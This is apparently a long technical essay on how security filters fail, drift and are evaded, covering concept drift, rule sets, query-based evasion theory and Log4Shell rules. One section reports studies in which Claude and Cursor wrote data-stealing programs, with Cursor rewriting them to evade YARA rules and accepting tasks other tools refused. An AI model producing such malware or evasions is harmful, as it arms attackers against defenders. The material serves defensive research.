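Whether a broken filter should let traffic through (fail open) or block it (fail closed) depends on which mistake does more harm. Most websites would rather accept a few bots than turn away every visitor. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make biological weapons should probably fail closed, because an hour without answers on that subject does little damage. A mail server can instead hold messages for a few minutes while engineers restore the filter.

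Failing open reduces protection even when it is the right choice. After Cloudflare switched off its rules in 2019, it took 45 minutes to test a fix and turn them back on. Until then, customers had only the company's other protections.

The right response can also depend on whether the filter fails on one email or on all of them. If the filter lets through any email that exceeds the time limit, an attacker can add slow text to a phishing email to get it delivered, so an email that times out should go to the slow detector. But if the filter fails completely, sending every email to the slow detector could overwhelm it. In the earlier cascade, the slow detector received 2% of the mail, so sending it everything would multiply its load by 50.

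### How much delay is worth it

Graham-Cumming gives a good reason for releasing rules quickly. Working attack code often appears soon after a software flaw becomes public, and a new rule can protect websites until their owners install a fix. In May 2019, Cloudflare protected its customers this way against a serious flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint.

The rule that caused the July outage was a routine change. Cloudflare was processing 476 changes to its rules every 60 days. At that pace, if one change in 10,000 brought down the network, an outage would happen about every three and a half years.

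A rough formula shows when staging is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that an update is faulty, L the damage if the fault reaches everyone, a the damage per hour that the attack does without the new rule, and t the delay in hours. If the delay would reveal the fault, it is worthwhile when:

p × L > a × t

Suppose one update in 10,000 is faulty and a fault that reached everyone would cost $10 million. The expected loss is then $1,000 per update. Delaying an update by ten minutes is worthwhile if the attack does less than $6,000 of damage an hour, but delaying it by a full day is worthwhile only if the attack does less than about $42 an hour.

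Even ten minutes of testing would have revealed the worst of these failures. Cloudflare's automated tests detected a problem about three minutes after the faulty rule went out in 2019, and in December 2025 the company declared an incident within three minutes. CrowdStrike's update crashed a machine the next time Windows reported communication between programs. McAfee's fault also affected machines immediately, but only those with the affected version of Windows. In an emergency, a company can therefore skip the day of log-only running, but it should keep the ten minutes on test machines and a brief trial on a small share of traffic.

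Such a short trial would still let rare false alarms through, so an emergency rule should be as narrow as possible, even if it misses variants. DigiCert had revoked 60 certificates after the attack that led to Microsoft's faulty detection. Microsoft could have released a list of those certificates' hashes at once, with little risk to trusted certificates, while it tested a broader rule in stages.

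## How coverage decays as traffic changes

The mailbox rule stays the same after its release while the mail it checks keeps changing. Attackers may switch to fake parcel notices because those earn more. A programmer may rewrite the phishing kit that many gangs use, which changes every link it produces. The company may hire a new supplier whose genuine emails look like warnings, or a tax deadline may bring in mail on a subject missing from the training data. These changes lower the filter's recall or raise its false alarms, even though nobody is trying to beat this particular filter. Researchers call such change *concept drift*.

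New attack families don't arrive at a steady pace. *DRIFT* (2026) tracks domain generation algorithms, which malware uses to make up large numbers of internet addresses to contact. Its collection contained 58 families of these algorithms in 2017 and gained 23 over the next six years. It gained 67 in 2024 and none in 2025. A change in the data sources could explain part of the jump, but a filter trained in 2023 would still have encountered the new families.

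### Why a split by date gives lower scores

Splitting emails randomly into training and test sets overstates a filter's performance because copies of the same attack end up in both sets. It also lets the filter train on emails newer than many of those in the test set, while a filter in real use can learn only from past emails.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this matters for two well-known Android malware classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. They used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malware. The scores are F1:

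| How the researchers divided the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| At random across all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

With a split by date, families that first appeared in 2015 are new to the classifier, as they would have been to its users.

Even with a split by date, a classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones if the harmless and harmful apps come from different periods. The share of malware in the test also has to be realistic. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even with the split by date, but a detector that flagged every app would score 0.95 on the same test.

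The dates themselves can be wrong. Every Windows program has a field for its compile time, but its author can enter a false one. Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, compared this field with the date of first upload to VirusTotal for 2.9 million files. The two disagreed about as often for harmless programs as for malware. Some build tools cause innocent mismatches by replacing the time with a fixed marker, so that the same source code always produces an identical file. Raff and Kapoor also trained models to estimate the upload date from a file's contents, but the estimates were too inaccurate to put files in date order.

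Upload dates are more reliable, but they show only that a file existed by that date. Raff and Kapoor cite earlier work in which an antivirus company could have a sample 100 days before it reached VirusTotal. Some "new" malware in a test set may therefore be older than the training data. Mail providers have less of this problem, because their servers record when each message arrived.

### Measuring decay with the area under time

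A single F1 score for two years of data doesn't show when the filter got worse. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore score each month separately and summarise the months with a measure called *area under time* (AUT). If f_k is the score in month k and there are N months:

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) × sum of (f_k + f_(k+1))/2, for k from 1 to N − 1

The formula averages each pair of neighbouring months and then averages the results. Any score between 0 and 1 can serve as f, and a filter that was perfect every month would have an AUT of 1. Here are the monthly recall figures of two imaginary phishing filters:

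| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Filter B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

For filter A, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.95, 0.945, 0.935, 0.755 and 0.54, and their mean is the AUT, 0.825. Filter B has the same AUT, but it loses five points every month, so the engineer can plan its replacement. Filter A's score barely drops until the month it fails. The AUT is useful for comparing filters over the same period, but it has to be reported with the monthly scores.

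The length of the period also affects which filter performs best. Over 24 months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32, and a neural network using DREBIN's features 0.64. For the first few months, however, DREBIN did better than the neural network. A team that replaces its classifier every quarter might reasonably choose DREBIN.

### The antivirus record

*CloudAV* (Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, 2008) tested ten antivirus products on malware collected over the previous year. The products used signatures from the day after collection ended, which were not updated during the test.

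| Malware collected within the last | Lowest recall | Average of the ten | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 57.5% | 73.9% | 89.2% |
| 1 month | 38.8% | 63.1% | 84.0% |
| 1 week | 39.6% | 59.6% | 78.5% |

The table shows how far the companies were behind the newest malware even with fully updated signatures, so it doesn't strictly measure decay. On average, an engine took 48 days to start detecting a new threat. The figures also give an idea of what would happen if the updates stopped, since an unchanged list would probably do no better on next week's malware than on last week's.

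Antivirus companies kept up with new malware by adding signatures. Oberheide and colleagues cite a Microsoft survey that found more than 45,000 new variants of backdoors, trojans and bots in the second half of 2006, or about 250 a day. By 2025 there were millions of new malware files a day, too many for a list with one entry per file to remain the main defence.

The companies therefore added methods that don't need a sample of the exact file. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the roughly 70 products on VirusTotal now combine signatures for known threats with machine learning and *heuristics*, rules of thumb about what makes a file suspicious. Some products also watch what a program does while it runs.

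Another change was to move the list off the user's computer. In CloudAV, a small program on each computer sends a file's hash to a central service. If the service has a stored verdict, it returns that verdict at once. Otherwise it receives the file and checks it with ten antivirus engines and two systems that observe behaviour. Computers in the university labs that tested CloudAV ran programs about 20,500 times a day, but only 217 different ones. The service answered more than 99.8% of requests from stored verdicts and took about 1.3 seconds to check an unfamiliar file.

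With cloud lookup, a new verdict protects every computer immediately, with no update to download. The service can also search its records for computers that ran the file before anyone knew it was malware. Each hash still matches only one exact file, so the improvement in recall came from the engines behind the lookup. Together they caught 98% of the year's malware, compared with 83% for a single engine.

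### How rule sets grow

Network monitoring has moved away from fixed patterns more slowly. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) points out that many security teams still rely heavily on them. *Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) studied a company that monitors hundreds of customers' networks with its own rules and three commercial sets, about 130,000 rules in all. Records of the company's own rules go back to 2008, but those of the commercial sets cover only the last two or three years of the study.

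| Rule set | Rules at the start | Rules at the end | Rules kept in use without a meaningful update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own | 20 | 2,065 | 65% |
| ET Pro for Snort | 46,074 | 53,000 | 84% |
| ET Pro for Suricata | 39,546 | 43,863 | 68% |
| VRT | 9,908 | 12,760 | 97% |

All four rule sets grew because people added rules steadily and removed them only now and then. The ET Pro sets shrank in occasional purges, mostly of rules for attackers' servers and certificates that were no longer in use. The company deleted 12% of its own rules without ever having changed them, compared with at most 0.6% for the commercial sets.

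Vermeer and colleagues also read 50 randomly chosen updates from each set. In the ET Pro sets, all the updates they read replaced outdated details about a threat, such as a malicious address. Of the updates to the company's own rules, 36% made a rule narrower and only 10% made one broader. The company's rules that had caused at least one false-positive incident received an average of 1.74 updates, twice as many as rules that had caused only genuine incidents. This is a bad sign for coverage, because analysts notice a rule that wastes their time with false alarms but have no reason to look at one that misses a new version of an attack and produces no alert.

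Few of the rules produced useful alerts. From mid-2009 to mid-2018 the company recorded 62 million alerts, and 672 rules (0.5%) accounted for 80% of them. Analysts investigated 1.2% of the alerts, and only 0.3% belonged to incidents that put a customer at risk. About 2,600 rules (2%) raised alerts for those incidents, while 85% of all rules never raised an alert. The 85% figure is probably too high, because the alert records end in 2018 and the rule records run until 2021, so the newest rules could not appear in the alert records. A rule that never raised an alert may also be a good one for an attack that never reached these customers.

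The company's own rules led to the most incidents per week when they were new. The number fell within several weeks and then stayed at a lower level. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that the threats moved on, or that customers fixed the weaknesses the attacks relied on. Only the first would mean the rules had lost coverage, and the alert records aren't enough to tell the two apart.

### Recent measurements

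EMBER2024 contains 3.2 million files that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. Joyce and colleagues trained a static classifier on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the next 12. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 94.5% of the malware, so it lost little coverage over those three months.

The classifier did worse on two smaller groups of malicious files: 2,709 from 75 families that were missing from the training data, and 6,315 that every antivirus product on VirusTotal had missed at first. On a measure that summarises precision over all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.997 on the full test set, 0.90 on the new families and 0.57 on the files the products had missed. Malware made up half of the full test set but only about 1% of the test on new families and 2% of the test on missed files. A smaller share of malware lowers precision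 by itself, so the drop from 0.997 to 0.90 may exaggerate the difficulty of new families. The missed files were clearly harder than the new families, because the classifier scored lower on them even though malware was about twice as common in that test.

A change in traffic can also show up first as more false alarms. Canale trained a static classifier on the first three months of BODMAS, a collection of Windows files from 2019 and 2020, and set its threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. The actual rate was 0.35% in January 2020 and 0.62% in February, about six times the target, then fell to 0.05% by May. Monitoring only the AUC would have missed the increase, since it never dropped below 0.9986. The classifier still ranked malware above harmless files almost perfectly, but the harmless files' scores had shifted and more of them crossed the fixed threshold.

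Over many years the losses can be much larger. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained four kinds of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014. These are the results for the one that did best at the start:

| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month of 2013 and of 2014 | 97.5 | under 2% | 2.7% |
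| 2016–2017 | 59.5 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Here the false alarms became rarer as the classifier got worse, so users would have had less and less to complain about.

F1 fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered in 2019–2022, and fell sharply again between 2023 and 2024. Some of this may come from the data, because the collection has relatively little malware for 2017, 2023 and 2024, and F1 drops when malware is rarer even if the classifier catches the same share of it. The share of malware missed doesn't depend on how rare malware is, and it also shows a severe loss of coverage. On an older Android collection, the same kind of classifier's F1 fell from 86 to 67 after two years and then levelled off at 68.

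A slow detector may hold up better over a similar period. *Moirae* (2026) uses AI agents to run each Android app and judge its behaviour, without training on labelled apps. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while one classifier trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% to 62%. However, the models behind the agents may have already learned about malware from the test years, which would give them an unfair advantage. The agents' recall still fell to about 77% in 2021, because some apps did nothing harmful while the agents were watching.

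### Decay by type of filter

These studies used different data and different measures, so they allow only a rough comparison:

| Filter | What happened over time |
|---|---|
| Hash signature | Keeps matching the same file, but misses any changed version from the first day |
| Network rules, many based on fixed strings and addresses | Most incidents in the first weeks, then a lower, steady level (Vermeer and colleagues) |
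| Static classifier for Windows files | Recall of 97.8% one month after training and 96.2% ten months later (Canale) |
| Static classifier for Android apps | Missed under 2% of malware at first and about half after two to three years (Haque and colleagues) |
| Behavioural rules for Windows files | Roughly steady for a year (Saul and colleagues) |

None of the studies tracked a fixed set of byte patterns in isolation. The antivirus figures come closest, but they mix byte patterns with hashes and heuristics.

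One would expect this order, since attackers change a file's bytes more often than they change what the program does. But the differences within one type of filter can be as large as those between types. The static classifier that Saul and colleagues tested missed 17% of malware after a year, while Canale's missed about 4%, although both were decision-tree models using similar features and both studies drew on BODMAS. Canale trained on three months of files, while Saul and colleagues trained on one month and kept only files with sandbox reports. Either difference might explain the gap, but neither study tested this.

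A new source of traffic can reduce coverage more than the passage of time. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) describes a detector built on a language model with eight billion parameters. With fixed thresholds, its recall showed no clear downward trend over nine months of BODMAS data. At the same thresholds, it missed about half of the malware from another collection. It still ranked those files well, so new thresholds would have recovered much of the loss. A mail provider that buys a smaller competitor could see a similar drop in coverage as soon as it starts filtering the competitor's mail.

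### Why there is no half-life

A filter's half-life is the time in which its recall falls by half. Engineers could use the half-life of each type of filter to decide when to replace it, but only if the filter loses the same proportion of its recall in every period. Filter A in the earlier example did not. Its recall fell from 0.95 to 0.93 over its first four monthly scores, a rate that implies a half-life of about eight years and a recall of 0.92 in month five. Its actual recall in month five was 0.58.

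Attacks are unevenly distributed, which makes such sudden drops likely. In EMBER2024, 12 of 6,787 malware families account for 34% of the malicious files. Suppose one campaign sends 30% of a provider's phishing emails and the filter catches 95% of every campaign. If the attackers rewrite that campaign's template and the filter misses all the new emails, recall drops from 95% to 66.5% in a day. Changes in a hundred small campaigns might go unnoticed. Recall can rise without any change to the filter if the rewritten campaign ends and older ones make up a larger share of the phishing emails.

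### Old rules and old attacks

A filter can lose most of its recall on current traffic and still catch every copy of the attack it was built for. In the CloudAV study, the antivirus products did much better on year-old malware than on the newest samples. Old malware also keeps circulating. Haque and colleagues found ten Android families that appeared in every year of their collection up to 2024, and the features of most of them changed little.

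Security analysts keep old rules because attackers may still use old tools. One analyst told Vermeer and colleagues that even when a tool has a newer version, "you cannot say for certain that an actor wouldn't use the old version". The alert records support this. The researchers examined 50 of the 672 busiest rules, and about half detected scanning for weaknesses or attempts to exploit well-known flaws, which attackers carry out every day. Another 28% of the sample had been quiet until a single event set them off, in some cases thousands of times in one day. Deleting every rule that seemed inactive would have lost those detections.

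## How attackers adapt to a fixed filter

An attacker whose phishing emails stop arriving can try to find out what is blocking them. Anyone can open an account with a large mail provider, so the attacker can send test messages there and check which ones arrive. A fixed filter makes this easier because the same message gets the same result until someone changes the filter. Until then, a version that gets through once will get through to every recipient.

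If a copy of the filter leaks, an attacker can test messages against it in private, with almost no effort and without the defender having any record of the tests. Antivirus programs that store their signatures on the user's computer have this weakness by design, since an attacker can buy a copy.

### Learning about a filter by testing it

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) worked out how many tests an attacker needs to evade a filter. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it allows, can submit any other message, and learns the verdict each time. In their model, every change to the original message makes it less useful to the attacker, since a phishing email with half its words replaced will probably fool fewer people. The attacker wants the most useful version that gets through, and finding it can take much less knowledge of the filter than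 copying the whole filter would.

A conjunction signature, which matches only messages that contain every string on a list, is the easiest kind of filter to learn. The attacker takes a blocked message and changes one feature at a time. If the verdict changes, that feature is on the list. With 200 possible features, the attacker can learn the whole signature in 200 tests.

Linear classifiers, such as logistic regression, add up weighted features, so a single change may not affect the verdict. When each feature is either present or absent, as words are, finding out whether a feature can matter may take an impractical amount of computation. But Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker doesn't need to know this. If every change counts equally, the attacker can use a manageable number of tests to find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. *Near-Optimal Evasion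 of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended the approach to a broader class of classifiers, again without reconstructing the boundary between blocked and allowed messages.

Lowd and Meek tried this on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated attacker could add or remove words from a list, and the researchers ran the search 1,000 times for each filter and list. The table gives the medians:

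| Words the attacker could change | Naive Bayes filter: changes / tests | Maximum entropy filter: changes / tests |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 23 / 261,000 | 10 / 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | 34 / 25,000 | 12 / 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 31 / 23,000 | 12 / 9,000 |

More than half of the successful searches found a solution that needed at most 17% more changes than the best possible one. The table leaves out searches that couldn't start because the attacker found no first word that affected the verdict. This happened in 16% of runs against the naive Bayes filter and 28% against the other filter.

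A provider would probably notice 9,000 similar messages to one account. But the researchers designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they expected an attacker who knew something about spam to need far fewer tests. Their filters also blocked 10% of legitimate mail. A usable filter would have to be looser, so an attacker could probably get past it with fewer changes.

The results also depend on the filter staying the same and answering consistently. Lowd and Meek left open how well the method would work against a filter that gives noisy answers or is often retrained.

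### How many mistakes decoys can force

Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* that an attacker can force a certain number of mistakes from any defender's software, even if it corrects the signature after every mistake.

In their model, an item is harmful if it contains all of n particular strings. The attacker fills the early attacks with decoys, extra strings that look just as suspicious to the software as the real ones. This is a form of the pollution described earlier, but every label is correct. If each real string has r candidates, including itself, there are r^n possible signatures.

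For example, suppose the real signature has two strings. The first is A, B, C or D, and the second is P, Q, R or S. The early attacks contained all eight strings, so any of 16 pairs could be the signature. The next item contains A, B, P, Q, R and S. It is harmful if the signature is one of the eight pairs that include A or B, and harmless if it is one of the eight that include C or D. Either verdict is wrong for eight of the pairs, so in the worst case the software makes a mistake, learns the right answer and still has eight pairs left. Three more items can cut these to four, two and one, with a mistake each time.

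That makes four mistakes, and the general minimum is n × log r, with the logarithm to base 2. If the software makes some of its choices at random, the expected minimum is half as large. The numbers get much worse if the defender refuses to accept one of the two kinds of error:

| What the defender requires | Mistakes an attacker can force | 2 strings, 4 candidates each | 4 strings, 16 candidates each |
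|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | n × log r | 4 | 16 |
| No false alarms | n × (r − 1) | 6 missed attacks | 60 missed attacks |
| No missed attacks | r^n − 1 | 15 false alarms | 65,535 false alarms |

To avoid all false alarms, the software can flag an item only if it contains every string that might still be necessary, which at first means all eight. The attacker drops one decoy from each new attack. The software misses that attack and then stops requiring the missing string, but the next attack lacks another decoy, so the software misses it too. This continues until all six decoys are gone. Engineers usually come close to requiring zero false alarms, because they reject rules that match harmless items.

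To avoid missing any attacks, the software has to flag every item that contains any of the 16 pairs. Each false alarm on a harmless item with one string from each group rules out only one pair, so it takes 15 of these false alarms to find the right pair.

These are worst cases, and the model's assumptions favor the defender in some ways. The attacker can't change the real signature, so every mistake brings the software closer to it. The software also updates after every item. A provider that updated its filter once a day would let through a whole day's emails for each mistake, so four mistakes could mean four days of phishing. Venkataraman and colleagues point out that an existing learning algorithm, Winnow, needs only about n × (log r + log n) mistakes, or roughly six in the small example. *On the Convergence Rates of Learning-based Signature Generation Schemes* (Valizadeh and van Dijk,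 2019) reports simulations in which a filter that learned fast enough could still contain a worm.

The proof also assumes that the attacker can find convincing decoys. If the real strings rarely occur together in normal traffic, and the software only has to classify attacks and normal traffic correctly, the minimum number of mistakes can be much lower. With ten strings and 16 candidates for each, the general minimum is 40. If at most five of the ten real strings appear together in normal traffic, the proven minimum for a linear classifier is 4. A language model that can identify why an email is phishing might also rule out an odd footer immediately, so the footer wouldn't work as a decoy.

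### Why no detector can be perfect

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, asked whether a program could examine any other program and always decide correctly whether it was a virus, meaning that it infects other programs. Suppose such a detector exists. An attacker could write a program that runs the detector on the program itself and does the opposite of what the detector predicts:

- If the detector calls it a virus, the program infects nothing, so it isn't one.
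- If the detector calls it harmless, the program infects other files, so it is a virus.

Either verdict is wrong, so no detector can be right about every program. Computer scientists call such a problem *undecidable*.

This proof has little bearing on how well a real filter will work. Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the proof guarantees an error on one specially constructed program, and a detector could still be right nearly all the time. The proof also applies equally to slow and fast detectors, because it covers any program that analyses other programs, including an LLM. A defender can also limit the damage without deciding whether a program is a virus, for instance by making the program write to a temporary copy of the files.

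Cohen also remarks, less formally but more usefully for someone building a filter, that defenders can write a check for any particular virus, but any particular check can be avoided by a new virus. Attackers who know a threshold can stay below it. For example, if a rule blocks any account that downloads 1,000 customer records in an hour, a thief who knows the rule can take 900.

### Two studies of malware written by models

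Language models make it easy to produce new variants. Two 2026 studies tested whether signatures can still detect them, and their results at first seem to contradict each other.

Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 programs that find files, encrypt them and send them to a server. For half, the researchers also gave the model a history of its earlier versions and told it to write something different. They kept only programs that worked, which cost $0.41 to $0.73 each.

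A single signature detected all 200 programs, even though they varied a great deal. All 100 in the second half encrypted files in a different way, and software that groups programs by structure could classify few of the components for searching, encrypting or connecting the program's parts. The signature worked because every version loaded its modules by the same names and called them in the same way.

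In *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware* (2026), Roedig, Murphy and colleagues had the coding tool Cursor write a script that copies a folder, compresses it and sends it to a server, along with YARA rules to detect the script. Cursor then rewrote the script to get past the rules, updated the rules to catch the new version, and repeated this until there were seven versions. Every new version got past the existing rules by disguising strings and using different programs to send the data.

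The researchers also ran all seven versions under two monitoring tools, strace and Falco. Each version opened the same folder, ran the same compression program and connected to the same server.

| | Hortea and colleagues | Roedig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Working versions | 200 | 7 |
| Could the model test its code against the rules? | No | Yes |
| What every version kept | Module names and the way the program calls them | Folder, compression program and server |
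| Signatures | One caught every version | Each new version got past the existing rules |
| Behavioural monitoring | Not tested | Showed the same actions every time |

The signature in the first study worked because the module names stayed the same. The researchers' instructions fixed those names, and the model had no information that a signature depended on them. An attacker who could test programs against the signature would probably change the names quickly. Hortea and colleagues also warn that a program written as a single piece would have no module boundaries to match. They left out sequences made up only of ordinary programming vocabulary, but published no false-alarm rate on harmless programs.

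The script's actions were harder to change, because it can't steal a folder without reading it. But the behavioural result was also partly due to the experiment's design. One of the two Falco rules looked for access to that folder, and the other looked for a connection to that specific server and port. A real attacker could easily use another server, and the second rule would then fail just as a signature would.

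A rule that matched the general pattern of reading sensitive files and then sending data out would be harder to evade. But Falco evaluates each event separately, so it can't check for that order without additional software, and a legitimate backup may perform the same actions. Roedig and colleagues also note that a human would probably have written broader YARA rules than Cursor did. Cursor tried to evade only the YARA rules, not the monitoring.

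### Revisions to the Log4Shell rules

Log4j is a library that many Java programs use to write log entries. On December 9, 2021, a tweet revealed a flaw, now called Log4Shell, that made Log4j treat certain text in a log entry as a command. An attacker could take over a server just by getting it to log the right text. Companies that run *web application firewalls*, which filter requests before they reach a website, had to write rules immediately.

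Cloudflare recorded the first attempted attack nine minutes after the public disclosure of the Log4j vulnerability. Graham-Cumming and Martinho report in *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure* that the early attacks used a few recognisable strings, which simple rules stopped. Disguised versions were fairly rare for the first couple of days and then became common. Some used standard encodings, which a firewall can reverse before it looks for a pattern. Others used Log4j's command language to build the suspicious words out of pieces, so a filter had to account for how Log4j would interpret the text.

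Cloudflare blocked an average of 5,483 requests a minute on December 10 and 27,439 a minute on December 12. These figures reflect the intensity of the attacks but exclude requests that got past the rules.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes dated notes on changes to its own firewall rules. These are the main changes to its Log4Shell rule:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 10, 2021 | First version, then a second that adjusted the matching and checked more headers |
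| December 11, 2021 | Two more versions with adjusted matching, one of which checked more headers |
| December 17, 2021 | Improved matching and inspection of headers |
| January 28, 2022 | Four separate rules for different parts of a request, with more signatures |
| March 30, 2022 | One combined rule again |
| August 22, 2022 | Four separate rules again, with more signatures |
| October 5, 2022 | Removal of false alarms found in the August version |
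| October 4, 2023 | Improved detection |

AWS released four versions of the rule in two days and was still improving detection almost two years later. Attackers' disguises probably don't explain every change, because the first four versions came out while disguised attacks were still rare at Cloudflare, and some changes made the rule check parts of a request that it had never checked. The broader matching in the August signatures also caused false alarms, and AWS took 44 days to release a version that fixed them.

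Other companies faced the same trade-off. Google updated its rule over several days and let customers turn off the more sensitive signatures if they produced too many false positives (Kiner and Reisfeld, 2021, *Google Cloud Armor WAF rule to help mitigate Apache Log4j vulnerability*). Kiner and Reisfeld also warned that the rule might not detect every attack. Cloudflare offered an additional rule with broader protection and a higher false positive rate (Gabor and Bluehs, 2021, *Protection against CVE-2021-45046, the additional Log4j RCE vulnerability*).

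AWS's *Document history* shows a similar record for PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in the programming language PHP that became public in October 2026. It lists a rule for one flaw on October 21. On October 22, AWS added a rule for the other flaw and then improved the signatures for both. This isn't clear evidence that attackers had adapted, because the notes don't mention evasion and the second rule was for a different flaw. AWS listed no further changes to its PHP rules through November 17, which could mean that the rules worked well or that few attackers tried to get around them.

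### Matching what the attack has to keep

The best way to counter evasion is to match something the attack needs. For Log4Shell, Graham-Cumming and Martinho recommended treating any use of the characters that open a Log4j command as suspicious. Attackers could disguise the words inside the command, but it still had to begin with those characters. The drawback is that harmless requests can contain them too.

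Phishing emails rarely have an invariant this firm. Even the behavioural rule for the mailbox email has an exception for approved suppliers, which attackers can try to exploit.

Even a filter based on a good invariant may only delay attackers. Cloudflare kept urging its customers to install the corrected version of Log4j, partly because text can reach a server's log without passing through the firewall.

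### Giving attackers less feedback

Defenders can keep their rules secret. AWS describes its firewall rules in enough detail for customers to use them, but leaves out details that would help attackers get around them. Secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to write a variant that evades the rules on the first attempt, but the attacker can still send requests and see which ones get through.

Secrecy also makes it harder for customers to check their protection. In the forum thread *F5 Rules for AWS WAF*, a customer asked whether rules from the security company F5 covered Log4Shell. An F5 employee said they did, but the customer could not inspect the rules and asked for an official announcement.

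Delaying the verdict slows down an attacker who needs each answer to choose the next test. Running 10,000 tests takes less than three hours at one per second, but about 14 months if each answer takes an hour. But an attacker can send all the tests at once if none depends on another's answer. This is true of the 200 tests that reveal a conjunction signature, so the delay would slow the attacker by only an hour. The delay would also leave legitimate senders waiting to find out that the filter had blocked their mail.

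The defender could also vary the filter's answers. Cohen suggested a threshold that keeps adapting so that attackers can't easily work it out. A filter can do something similar by deciding borderline cases at random, but it would no longer be deterministic, and an attacker could repeat a test several times and use the most common answer.

Keeping the filter on a server has fewer drawbacks. Attackers then have no copy to test in private, and each test leaves a record.

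### Acting on accounts

An attacker testing a filter sends many similar messages, which most legitimate users don't do, so the provider can limit or close the account instead of just blocking each message. Suppose an attacker needs 9,000 tests, the filter blocks half of them, and the provider closes an account after 20 blocked messages. The attacker would need 225 accounts. That is a real obstacle if each account requires a verified phone number or a payment, but a minor one if accounts are free and a program can open them.

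The provider can also look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or nearly identical messages. But unrelated people may share an internet address, and a faulty rule does more harm when it closes accounts. If the filter wrongly flagged the payroll firm's 400 monthly emails, this policy would close the firm's account after the first 20.

AI companies can also monitor and close the accounts of attackers who use their models to write the variants. Attackers could avoid this by running a model privately, and Hortea and colleagues also tested seven small models that could be used this way. The best, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced a working file-search module in only 5% of attempts, and the five smallest never did. Larger models can be downloaded too, but the study didn't test any. Safeguards differ between companies. Roedig and colleagues chose Cursor because it accepted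 their requests, while several other coding tools refused to help with openly malicious tasks.

### Keeping a slow detector behind the filter

If a model also checks messages that the filter lets through, the attacker has to get past both. An ordinary cascade doesn't do this, so the provider also has to send the model a random audit sample of the messages that pass the filter. Attackers can't predict which of these messages the model will check.

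For the provider with 10 million emails a day, checking 1% would cost about $100 a day at the earlier price. If a reworded campaign sent 340 copies past the filter, the chance that the model would read at least one is:

1 − 0.99^340 ≈ 97%

Most of the copies would still reach their recipients, but the provider could then remove them from mailboxes and build a new filter. For a single email to one executive, the chance is only 1%, so the provider might send all mail for people in sensitive positions to the model.

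Attackers can study the slow detector as well. Hortea and colleagues point out that an attacker can buy access to the same commercial model a defender uses and revise an attack until the model accepts it. The defender can make this harder by giving the model information the attacker lacks, such as whether the recipient has ever corresponded with the sender. Rewording an email wouldn't change that history, though an attacker who had taken over a regular correspondent's account would have it too.

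## Keeping the filter current

The mailbox filter records an alert for every email it blocks but records nothing for the phishing emails it lets through. If the number of phishing emails it blocks falls from 500 a day in May to 100 a day in June, the alerts would look the same whether the campaign had ended or the attackers had changed their wording and were now getting 400 emails a day past the filter.

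User complaints fill only part of the gap, because people who type a password into a fake page often don't realize the page is fake. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the image-sharing site Pinterest, the share of views that went to rule-breaking content was only weakly related to the number of confirmed user reports.

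An audit can measure misses by randomly sampling the emails the filter passed. Suppose the filter passes a million emails a day, and a careful check of 3,000 of them finds nothing harmful. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the passed emails could still be harmful, or about 1,000 a day. If the filter blocks 500 harmful emails a day, its recall could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

At the earlier price of $0.001 per email, this audit costs $3 a day. Lowering the limit to 100 misses a day would take a sample of 30,000 and cost $30. The engineer could instead combine ten days of small samples, but that would give only a ten-day average, which might hide a recent change. Meta has the same difficulty estimating how often people view content that breaks its rules, and for the rarest violations it can give only an upper limit.

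### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

If a filter gives scores, an engineer can use them to guess where its misses are. Suppose 20,000 of the million passed emails scored just below the threshold and 400 of those are harmful, while only 100 of the other 980,000 are. A random sample of 3,000 from the full million would contain one or two harmful emails on average. If the engineer instead samples 1,000 from the first group and 2,000 from the second, the sample will contain about 20, which also provides far more examples for the next update.

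The engineer then has to correct for the uneven sampling. Each sampled email from the first group stands for 20 emails (20,000 / 1,000), and each one from the second group stands for 490. In general, if π is the chance that the sample includes a particular email:

estimated misses = sum of 1/π over the harmful emails in the sample

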